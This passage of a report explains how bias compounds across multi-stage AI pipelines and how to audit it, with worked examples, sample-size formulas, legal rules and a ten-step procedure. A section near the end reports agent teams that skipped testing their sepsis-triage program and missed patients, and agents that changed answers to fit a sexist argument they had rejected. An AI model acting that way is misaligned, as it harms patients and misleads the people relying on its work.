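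Biases can also offset each other by accident, even in the steps that prepare data for a single model. Biswas and Rajan (2021), in *Fair Preprocessing*, studied 37 machine-learning pipelines by removing a preparation step and comparing the predictions. One pipeline, which rated people in Germany as good or bad credit risks, favored women by 0.5 percentage points. Without its two steps for condensing the data, it favored men by 11.7 points. Biswas and Rajan attribute the change to a step that keeps only the most predictive facts, which turned 3.6% of men's ratings and 1.1% of women's from good to bad. On its own, however, that step accounts for only 2.5 points of the 12.2-point shift. Madigan and colleagues likewise found that they could not predict the bias of a group of debating models from its members.

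### When the result depends on who else is left

So far, each stage has judged people one at a time. Failures can be much larger when a stage compares the people who remain. *Individual Fairness in Pipelines* (Dwork, Ilvento and Jagadeesan, 2020) gives the example of a company that hires a team and later promotes one of its members. The table shows the paper's calculation for two teams of five. In both, the company favors the most qualified person as strongly as individual fairness within the team allows.

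| Qualification, first team | Chance of promotion | Qualification, second team | Chance of promotion |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.8 | 35% | 0.8 | 57% |
| 0.8 | 35% | 0.6 | 36% |
| 0.7 | 25% | 0.3 | 7% |
| 0.5 | 5% | 0.2 | 0% |
| 0.2 | 0% | 0.1 | 0% |

The best person on the second team has a 57% chance, while two equally qualified people on the first team have 35% each. Someone rated 0.6 on the second team also has a better chance than someone rated 0.7 on the first.

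The proof that the unfairness has no limit uses an extreme case of this. Suppose a company divides its applicants into ten teams and hires one team at random, so everyone has the same 10% chance. It then promotes everyone it hired if they are team 7, and nobody otherwise. Each stage is fair on its own, because everyone who reaches it is treated the same. But someone in team 7 is certain to be promoted if hired, while an identical person in another team has no chance. Counted from the application, the gap is smaller, 10% against 0%, because each had only a 10% chance of being hired.

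No company would promote people this way, but the paper also shows how ordinary policies can do similar harm. A company that has trouble keeping minority employees might put its most talented ones on the same team so they can support each other, but they then compete for one promotion. If it instead puts each of them on a separate team of weaker colleagues, they are promoted more often but get smaller bonuses wherever bonuses depend on the team's average. A malicious company could pair each minority employee with a slightly more qualified majority colleague. The teams' average quality would then look similar, but minority employees would rarely be promoted.

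Auditors miss this unfairness if they check only each person's chance of being hired, the treatment of people within each team, or the teams' average quality. Dwork and colleagues acknowledge that evaluating the whole pipeline would catch it. A stage audit on real cases would also catch it by comparing equally qualified employees across many teams, but not if it treated each team as a separate test.

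Whether a pipeline looks fair still depends on the stage from which chances are measured. Suppose two similar applicants each have a 10% chance of being hired, but once hired, one would have a 90% chance of promotion and the other 10%. Measured from the application, their chances of promotion are 9% and 1%, which may be close enough to pass. If both are hired, the gap between their chances grows from 8 percentage points to 80.

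An AI pipeline can have this problem if a model compares cases with each other. For example, a model might receive résumés in batches of ten and pass on the best two, so an applicant's chance depends on the other nine. Scoring each résumé on its own can't cause the problem, since the score is the same whoever else applied.

### Designing the first stage around the later ones

Dwork and colleagues show how to guarantee fairness without fixing the whole pipeline in advance. The designers of the later stage set a limit on how differently it may treat two people on two given teams. The first stage must then give similar people similar chances of being placed on teams that the later stage will treat alike. If it does, the pipeline stays fair under any later rule within the limit. The company can change its bonus policy from year to year, but it may not switch to equal bonuses after learning who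 would have won the largest one.

If the later stage ignores a person's teammates, any individually fair first stage is enough. If the later stage ensures only that someone who replaces a similar team member gets a similar score, the first stage can use a lottery. It tosses a weighted coin for each applicant, with similar weights for similar people. If enough applicants succeed to fill the team, it picks the team from them at random. Otherwise, it starts again. The fairness guarantee holds for people who have been hired as well as for applicants, provided the weights are close enough together and the expected number of successes is at least one and a half times the team's size.

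A lottery can't ensure that a team has, say, two designers and three engineers. For such teams, the paper offers a method that first decides how many people to take from each level of quality and then selects fairly within each level. It works if the later stage's decisions depend only on how many people of each level are on the team, and if the company takes similar proportions from levels that are close in quality.

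Some later rules make the overall outcome unfair no matter which fair first stage precedes them. Suppose a company hires two of three identical people, a, b and c. It later scores both hires 0 if the pair is a and b, 1 if it is a and c, and 0.5 if it is b and c. Fair selection has to make the three pairs equally likely, so the expected scores are 1/3 for a, 1/6 for b and 1/2 for c. Only a change to the scoring rule can fix this.

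These guarantees require more than most companies could provide. Someone has to specify how similar every pair of people is, which Dwork and Ilvento call the main practical barrier to individual fairness. A company that buys a résumé filter and a ranking model from different vendors would also need a binding promise about how the ranking model treats any batch it might receive. Selection also has to involve chance, and an employer or a police force may be reluctant to explain a lottery to the people it affects.

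Blum and colleagues later studied how to screen people in several stages, treating the design as an optimization problem that balances performance and fairness.

### Recommender systems built from parts

Systems that recommend jobs, films or products show another way for accurate parts to produce unequal results. *From Models to Systems* (Hsu, DiCiccio and colleagues, 2024) describes the usual design. A retrieval step cuts millions of items to a few hundred or thousand, several models predict whether the user will view, click or apply, and a weighted sum of their predictions determines what the user sees. Here, the users are at risk of unfair treatment, not the people or products being recommended.

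Suppose a platform can show users one of two job ads. Users click on the first 60% of the time and apply 5% of the time. They click on the second 30% of the time and apply 20% of the time. The larger group of users mostly enjoys browsing, and the smaller group wants jobs to apply for. The models predict all four rates correctly for both groups. If the platform weights clicks and applications to please the average user, it will give clicks more weight and show everyone the first ad. The smaller group will then submit only a quarter as many applications as it would have if shown the second ad. Companies commonly use one set of weights for everyone because setting them by demographic group could itself be discriminatory.

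Hsu and colleagues proved an upper limit on the gap between users who have the same record but belong to different groups. The limit depends on the models' errors and on how far the platform's weights are from each group's preferences. Improving the models reduces only the part of the limit that comes from their errors, so an audit of each model's accuracy by group would miss a disparity caused by the weights.

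According to a second theorem, if the best items retrieved for one group are worse than those retrieved for another, a gap in final benefit remains even when every later stage works perfectly, because the system can't recommend an item it has already discarded.

To reduce the gap caused by the weights, Hsu and colleagues adjusted them by repeated trial, measuring both the total benefit to users and how evenly the groups shared it. They tested this on three public data sets and one artificial one, starting with models that already performed equally well for each group. On all four, their method produced more equal results than random search or tuning for total benefit alone, though on one the average benefit was slightly lower than with random search. The researchers simulated the differences in preference, so the experiment shows the tuning can work but not how large the gap is on a real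 platform.

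## Designing audits that catch the combined harm

To catch a combined disparity, an auditor has to follow the same people from one stage to the next, or compare who enters the pipeline with what happens to them at the end. Testing one model on a prepared set of cases is cheaper and may be all a vendor can do before a sale, but it can miss most of the harm.

### What each audit detects and misses

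| Audit | Data it needs | What it detects | What it misses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Component audit | Access to one model and a set of test cases | Bias in that model on those cases | Bias that depends on earlier stages, and whether the same people pass every stage |
| Stage audit | Group and result for everyone who reached the stage | Disparity that the stage adds | People removed earlier, and bias already in the files |
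| End-to-end audit | Group and final outcome for everyone who entered | The combined disparity | Which stage caused it, disparities that cancel, and harm along the way |
| Matched-pair test through the whole pipeline | Permission to run artificial cases from start to finish | The effect of a group signal on the final outcome | Rules that harm a group without reacting to the signal |
| Audit of linked logs | One case number across all stages, with every rejection recorded | The combined disparity and where it arose | People who never entered, and why a stage decided as it did |

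These audits can give very different results. In the version of the camera pipeline where each system reacts to the suspicion scores it receives, multiplying the component audit results gives a disparity of 1.33, while an end-to-end audit would find 1.57. Auditing each stage on the cases it actually receives would show the disparity growing from one system to the next.

Auditors can run component audits and matched-pair tests before launch, when the pipeline has not yet harmed anyone. The other three audits need real cases. A stage audit also needs some measure of merit or risk that earlier stages did not produce. An end-to-end audit needs fewer records per person but has to cover everyone who entered the pipeline. An employer can ask for race and sex on the application form, but a police force can't ask everyone who walks past a camera, so it would have to estimate the crowd's make-up from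 a sample of footage.

In a matched-pair test of the whole pipeline, the tester submits two versions of a case to the first stage, and each later stage works on the previous stage's output. If the first model writes a colder summary for one name, the second model receives that summary, so the final difference includes the inherited effect. Replaying a single stage measures only that stage's contribution and misses the inherited effect.

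Using pairs also reduces the sample an audit needs. Suppose a pipeline accepts 50% of the versions with group A names and 48% of those with group B names, and the two versions get different outcomes in 10% of pairs. About 1,960 pairs would usually be enough to detect the gap, while comparing unrelated people would take about 9,800 per group.

Yashwant, Dubey and colleagues (2026), in *Counterfactual Bias Testing for Application Tracking Systems*, ran this kind of test on a system that extracts facts from résumés and ranks them against a job description. They used language models to write 100 artificial candidates and added signals of sex, age, disability and other characteristics one at a time. Some candidates were unqualified, which let the researchers check whether a signal wrongly promoted people as well as whether it wrongly demoted them. For every signal, changes in scores and in who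 stayed on the shortlist were within the researchers' limits. But measures of how far candidates moved in the ranking and of the ranking's quality both gave borderline results, so an auditor who checked only scores and shortlists would have reported no concerns.

An audit that changes only a name or a sentence in a résumé leaves out how group membership shapes the rest of it. For *PopResume*, Yu, Park and Moon (2026) built 60,800 résumés from US population statistics, so that names, home states, education and experience combine roughly as they do in the real population. This let them separate the part of a score gap due to education and experience from the part due to names and addresses. An outcome ratio combines the two parts, so one can hide the other. If a group's stronger qualifications add three points to its average score and a bias against its names takes three away, the scores look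 equal. The split depends on treating education as a fair basis for selection, which is open to dispute if schools were themselves a biased earlier stage.

Linked logs come closest to a complete audit because auditors can calculate both the stage ratios and the end-to-end ratio from the same cases. Auditors can also use these ratios to check the data when a pipeline has a single route, since the product of the stage ratios must then equal the end-to-end ratio. If it doesn't, some cases are missing or skipped a stage.

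### Judging the whole system or each stage

Researchers disagree about whether to check for bias across the whole system or at each stage. Madigan and colleagues want the system tested as a whole, because they could not predict the bias of a group of models from its individual members. Stanford HAI's *When AI Systems Systemically Fail* (2023) makes a similar case for people who encounter several models. It describes a study of skin images in which three models were more likely than chance to all fail, or all succeed, on the same darker-skinned patients. For lighter skin this was slightly less likely than chance, and human dermatologists showed no such racial difference. Testing one model at a time could not reveal that pattern. Dutta and Kanungo, by contrast, want separate controls at each stage of police retrieval systems, because the bias they measured varied between stages.

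The US Supreme Court faced the same dispute in *Connecticut v. Teal* (1982). A Connecticut state agency required employees to pass a written test before considering them for promotion to supervisor.

| | Black candidates | White candidates | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Took the test | 48 | 259 | |
| Passed | 26 (54%) | 206 (80%) | 0.68 |
| Promoted, among those who passed | 11 (42%) | 35 (17%) | 2.49 |
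| Promoted, among all who took the test | 11 (23%) | 35 (14%) | 1.70 |

The test failed the four-fifths rule, but Black candidates as a group ended up with the higher promotion rate. The Court ruled five to four that the agency could not defend the test by pointing to the final result. The majority reasoned that the law protects each person's opportunity to compete, and a candidate eliminated by an unfair test gains nothing when the agency promotes someone else of the same race. The dissenters replied that this kind of claim is about how a group fares, so the group's overall result should decide it.

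Both sides gave reasonable answers, but to different questions. The ratio of 1.70 describes how the process treated Black candidates as a group, which matters to someone asking whether the agency's supervisors will be representative. The 22 Black candidates who failed have reason to care about the ratio of 0.68, which describes one decision that the agency could have changed.

Using only one of these standards also leaves gaps in accountability. If only the total counts, a vendor with a biased model can rely on another stage to offset the bias, and the disparity returns when someone replaces that other stage. If only the stages count, five vendors can each pass with a ratio of 0.95 while the employer hires from one group at 77% of the other's rate, and no vendor is responsible. Only the employer can answer for the total, so it makes sense to hold vendors to a stage standard and the employer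 to both.

### How many people each audit needs

Sample size often decides which audit is possible. Suppose five stages each have a ratio of 0.95, and the auditor wants an 80% chance of detecting the disparity at the usual 5% significance level. With pass rates p and q for the two groups, each group needs about this many people:

n = 7.85 × [p(1 − p) + q(1 − q)] ÷ (p − q)²

The 7.85 comes from the chosen power and significance level. At a single stage that passes 90% of one group and 85.5% of the other, the formula gives a sample of about 830 people per group. After five such stages, 59.0% of the first group and 45.7% of the second remain, and detecting this wider gap takes only about 216 people per group.

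| Pass rate at each stage, higher group | People per group to test one stage | People per group to test end to end |
|---|---|---|
| 90% | 830 | 216 |
| 55% | 5,160 | 5,160 |
| 50% | 6,270 | 8,460 |

At 50% pass rates the advantage reverses, because few people reach the end. Of 8,460 entrants from each group, about 264 from one and 205 from the other get through all five stages, and random variation in such small numbers obscures the gap. The two tests need the same sample size when about 55% of people pass each stage.

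The figures for a single stage count only the people who reach that stage, so they are realistic only for the first stage. At 50% pass rates, about 123,000 members of the disadvantaged group would have to apply for 6,270 to reach the fifth stage. A small employer could not test its last stage this way and would have to use matched pairs or replays.

Testing many stages also makes false alarms more likely. If five fair stages each have a 5% chance of looking biased, the chance that at least one does is about 23%. Lowering the threshold to 1% per stage cuts that chance to about 5%, but raises the number of people needed at a stage that passes 90% of people from 830 to about 1,230.

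When every stage shows a small gap in the same direction, pooling can help. Suppose five stage audits each give z = 1.2, where z is the estimated gap divided by its standard error. None comes close to the 1.96 needed for significance. If the results are independent, the auditor can add them and divide by the square root of five:

z = (1.2 + 1.2 + 1.2 + 1.2 + 1.2) ÷ √5 = 2.68

A result at least this far from zero would occur by chance less than 1% of the time. Stolzenberg and colleagues' pooled study of court decisions uses the same idea. The z-scores have to be added with their signs, and a positive z always has to mean harm to the same group. If one of the five were −1.2, the pooled figure would be 1.61 and no longer significant.

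Independence means that, if no stage were biased, a chance gap at one stage would not make a gap at another more likely. This can hold in a strict filter, even though the same people appear at several stages, if each person enters once and each stage's test counts only those who reached it. It fails when auditors test all five models on the same artificial résumés, because one oddly worded résumé can distort all five results. It can also fail when everyone goes through several steps, such as detention and sentencing, and an unrecorded fact about a person affects the decision at each step. An average correlation of 0.22 between the five results is enough to bring the pooled z below 1.96.

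### The level at which an auditor adds up results

Combining results from different jobs can hide a disparity completely. Suppose a model recommends 60% of one group and 40% of another for finance jobs, and the reverse for warehouse jobs. If half of each group applies for each kind of job, the overall rate is 50% for both groups, even though the model fails the four-fifths rule for both kinds of job.

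*Algorithmic Monocultures in Hiring* shows that combining results across positions can hide adverse impact. The Stanford-led study covers about 4 million applications to 1,746 positions at 156 employers, all scored by the vendor pymetrics from how applicants played online games. Across all positions, the vendor's models recommended 52.5% of Black and 58.3% of white applicants, a ratio of 0.90. The researchers also examined each position separately, counting adverse impact where the ratio was below 0.80 and the gap was statistically significant. Of the 772 positions with enough data, 10.6% showed adverse impact on Black applicants, and about a quarter of Black applicants' applications went to those positions. Grouping positions by type of occupation hid nearly all of this adverse impact.

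The vendor says it works to remove bias from each model before use, and outside researchers who inspected seven of its models confirmed that it trained those models to avoid adverse impact. The results for real applicants are therefore evidence that a model can pass a check on the developer's data and still fail when an employer uses it. Sarah Bana, one of the researchers, told Smith (2026) in *Algorithmic Monoculture in Hiring* that the amount of bias surprised her because she had expected this vendor to be an example of best practice.

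Analyzing each position separately has drawbacks. Without a correction for testing hundreds of positions, 17.6% of them would have shown adverse impact on Black applicants, and some of those results would have been due to chance. The researchers also had to leave out positions where fewer than 30 applicants had stated their race, and about 60% of all applicants had not stated it.

Counting outcomes for each person can reveal another kind of harm, in which the same people fail everywhere. Among applicants who tried for ten positions, 4% received no recommendations from the models, which is more than independent decisions would produce. Comparing groups at any one position would not reveal this pattern.

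None of these figures is an end-to-end result, because the researchers did not know whom the employers interviewed or hired. Later interviews could have widened or narrowed the gap.

### Noise in agents' decisions

Agents can answer the same question differently each time, so an auditor needs to know how much results vary when nothing about the case has changed. Morla, Bellibatlu and colleagues (2026) show in *AgentFairBench* how easily comparing disparity with this variation can go wrong. They gave four models invented job applications, loan requests and medical cases, each in six versions with names suggesting Black, Hispanic or white men or women. They measured disparity as the highest of the six scores minus the lowest. In an earlier draft, they compared this spread with the difference between two runs of the same case, found that it was about 2.4 times as large, and concluded that the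 disparity was substantial.

Most of that was an artifact of comparing six scores instead of two. Six random scores usually span a wider range than two, just as the highest and lowest of six dice rolls are usually further apart than two rolls. If scores follow a bell curve, the average gap between the highest and lowest is 2.53 standard deviations for six scores and 1.13 for two. The average spread will therefore be about 2.25 times as large even if names have no effect.

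The corrected test compares the spread across six groups with the spread expected from six runs of one unchanged case. Before the correction, 32 of 40 combinations of model, task and prompt appeared to exceed the noise, but only ten did afterwards. Most of those ten came from a model that repeated its answers almost exactly, which left too little noise for a reliable baseline. An audit that reports the largest gap among many groups or stages risks the same error, because the largest of many random gaps is usually bigger than a typical one.

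A spread can also miss a small bias that always points the same way. Morla and colleagues averaged each group's scores over all the cases, then shuffled the group labels within each case 10,000 times to see how often chance alone would produce differences as large. After correction for multiple tests, four of 34 combinations still showed an effect, all in hiring. In those four, the highest and lowest group averages differed by 1.4 to 2.7 points out of 100, and names suggesting white men always scored lowest.

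Such small effects can still matter near a cut-off. One of the four models' combinations advanced 50% of applications with white men's names and 65% of those with Black women's names, a ratio of 0.77. These rates come from just 24 invented profiles, so they justify further testing but are not estimates for real applicants.

Every condition in AgentFairBench is a single model call, so the benchmark does not test pipelines, though some of the condition names suggest it does. In the panel condition, one model plays both an advocate and a skeptic in the same answer. In another condition, the model may ask for more information but receives none before it decides. Morla and colleagues found no general growth in disparity as the prompts became more elaborate, but they did not test what happens when one agent's output becomes another agent's input.

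A tester can measure noise in a real pipeline by including some identical pairs among the matched ones. In Yashwant and colleagues' test, one of the borderline results was for the neutral version, which carried no demographic signal, so a borderline result alone does not establish bias. Noise also increases the number of pairs an audit needs. If random variation raised the share of pairs with different outcomes from 10% to 30% in the earlier example, detecting the same two-point gap would take about 5,900 pairs instead of 1,960.

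### Reviewers inside the pipeline

Some pipelines include an agent that reviews decisions before they take effect. *Does Splitting a Triage Decision Across Agents Hide Bias* (Arslan, 2026) tested this arrangement in a simulated disaster with too few hospital beds. The simulation produced 2,304 results for pairs of patients with identical medical needs who differed in one characteristic, such as nationality or religion. In half, a single call to GPT-4o-mini assessed the patient, allocated a bed and checked its own decision. In the other half, four assessors, three allocators and two auditors, all running the same model, divided the work.

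Splitting the decision among nine agents left the amount of bias about the same. The two patients in a pair got different outcomes 6.9% of the time with one agent and 6.1% with nine, a difference well within chance. Arslan counts every pair with different outcomes as biased but does not report how often identical patients got different outcomes, so some of these differences may be noise.

Separate auditors flagged between 7% and 62% of decisions, depending on which rule they were checking, while an agent checking its own work flagged under 1%. Those rates include any false alarms, so they don't measure accuracy.

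When Arslan limited the auditors to one review per turn, they reviewed 65.6% of the biased pairs instead of 100%. They caught 85.7% of the biased pairs they reviewed, compared with 81.6% when they had unlimited time, so their judgment did not get worse. But because they could only catch pairs they reviewed, their overall catch rate fell from 81.6% to 56% (0.656 × 0.857). Evaluating the auditors only on the cases they reviewed would miss this drop.

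Changing the order of reviews recovered most of the lost coverage. Coverage rose to 91.7% when the auditors first reviewed cases where the patient was refused a bed or the explanation mentioned a protected characteristic. The coverage percentages match 21 of 32 biased pairs before the change and 22 of 24 after it, so the size of the improvement is uncertain. The catch rate rose from 56% to 79%, but this increase could be due to chance.

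A weakness of this order is that auditors review biased decisions with innocent-sounding explanations last. In Chataigner and colleagues' experiments, some agents explicitly rejected a sexist argument and then changed their answer to fit it. If auditors spent part of their time on randomly chosen cases, they would catch some of these decisions and get an unbiased estimate of how often the pipeline goes wrong.

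Adding more agents may reduce checking. In *Aligning AI Teams*, Srinivasan, Matthews and colleagues (2026) asked either one agent or a team of nine to build a program that decides which intensive-care patients to treat for sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. The program was supposed to catch at least 95% of cases and keep costs low. It could not do both, so the agents had to choose which goal to favor. With Claude Mythos Preview, the share of sepsis cases caught was 59 percentage points lower for the teams' programs than for the single agent's. The gap was about 35 points with two other models and five points or less with the remaining two.

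Agents in teams were less likely to test the finished program on real data, to discover that it was missing patients, and to fix the problem when they did. Together, these three behaviors statistically accounted for 84% of the gap. Having the agents review each other's work did not reliably help. The most reliable remedy combined a written safety specification with a lead agent responsible for the finished program and authorized to change any part of it. On a second task, building a news recommender, the gaps were smaller and the same behaviors explained less of them.

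Srinivasan and colleagues measured missed patients, not disparities between groups, and their agents wrote software instead of passing cases along. Still, if each agent checks just its own part, nobody will find a disparity that appears only in the final outcomes.

### What current rules require

The US guidelines that contain the four-fifths rule start with the whole selection process for a job. If the whole process has an adverse impact, the employer is expected to examine each step. Otherwise, federal agencies normally take no enforcement action over individual steps. Since *Teal*, this enforcement policy has not protected an employer from a lawsuit over a single step.

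A 1991 amendment to the civil rights statute normally requires plaintiffs to show which practice caused the disparity. They may challenge the whole process only if its elements can't be separated for analysis. An AI pipeline that logs each stage can probably be separated, so plaintiffs would need evidence about individual stages. If the records are poor, the operator might have to defend the pipeline's combined result.

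The Justice Department wants a stricter version of this requirement. *DOJ concludes employment disparate impact rules unconstitutional* (Knappenberger, 2026) reports that the department's June opinion calls for proof that the challenged practice caused the disparity, rather than another practice or an outside factor. The opinion does not bind courts, but if they adopted its view, a plaintiff with only an end-to-end ratio would lose, whatever the ratio. The plan to rescind the guidelines would also remove their test of the whole process, which is the closest thing in US hiring rules to an end-to-end audit.

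Demographic data may also become scarcer. In July 2026 the EEOC voted 2–1 to propose ending the annual reports in which larger employers state the sex and race of their workers (Greene, 2026, *Trump Administration Moves to Stop Collecting Demographic Data on U.S. Workers*). These reports cover employees, not applicants, so they cannot replace a pipeline's own logs, but they give outsiders a rough check on the final result. According to the law firm Seyfarth, one commissioner objected that employers would still need demographic data to analyze disparate impact.

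New York City's Local Law 144 requires automated tools that substantially assist hiring or promotion decisions to have had an independent bias audit within the past year. The auditor compares selection rates or scores by sex, by race and ethnicity, and by combinations of these, and the employer publishes a summary. The law sets no minimum ratio between groups' results, and it covers only the tool, not the whole hiring process. *Algorithmic Monocultures in Hiring* points out that the city's guidance also appears to let auditors merge data from different positions and employers, which made the disparities in the pymetrics data disappear. Compliance has been weak because employers decide for themselves whether the law applies to them.

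The European Union's AI Act classes many systems used in hiring, policing and public benefits as high-risk. Providers must examine the data used for these systems for bias and build in automatic logging, and organizations that use the systems must keep the logs for at least six months. These duties apply to each AI system, but the Act does not specifically require anyone to compare groups' final outcomes across a chain of systems. Six months may also be too short to connect a first decision with its final result. The duties were originally set to start on August 2, 2026, but in November 2025 the European Commission proposed postponing them to December 2, 2027 at the latest for uses such as hiring and policing. Organizations should check the amended text before relying on either date.

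### An audit procedure, in order

1. Before looking at any results, write down who counts as having entered the pipeline, which final outcome matters, which groups to compare, and whether being passed on at each stage helps or harms the person. Choose the level of comparison too, such as each job, benefits office or camera site.
2. Give every case one number that all stages share. Log each decision, including rejections, along with the information each stage received and the version of the model. Keep the logs until the slowest cases have finished.
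3. Calculate the end-to-end ratio for each job or site before pooling them, and report its margin of error. If few people reach the end, calculate how large a disparity the test could detect, so that nobody mistakes a small sample for a fair result.
4. Calculate the stage ratios from the same cases and check that they multiply to the end-to-end ratio. Look for large ratios that offset each other, even when the total is close to one.
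5. If several stages show small gaps in the same direction, pool their results, after checking whether the tests share cases or anything else that could make them agree.
6. Run matched pairs through the whole pipeline, with identical pairs among them to measure noise. Count how often each group's version does better, since noise alone can make many pairs disagree.
7. Where a gap appears, replay the stages one at a time, changing only what each one inherits, to separate the bias a stage adds from the bias it passes on.
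8. Find out about the people whom early stages removed. Bana advises employers to let a random subset of applicants through the first stage and see how they do. In a policing or fraud pipeline, this would expose innocent people to investigation, so the operator should run the later models on a random sample of unflagged cases without acting on the results.
9. Make one person responsible for the final outcomes, with authority to change any stage. If the pipeline has reviewers, measure what share of all cases they review as well as how well they judge them, and choose some of those cases at random.
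10. After any repair or model update, return to the third step, because either can change how the stages combine.
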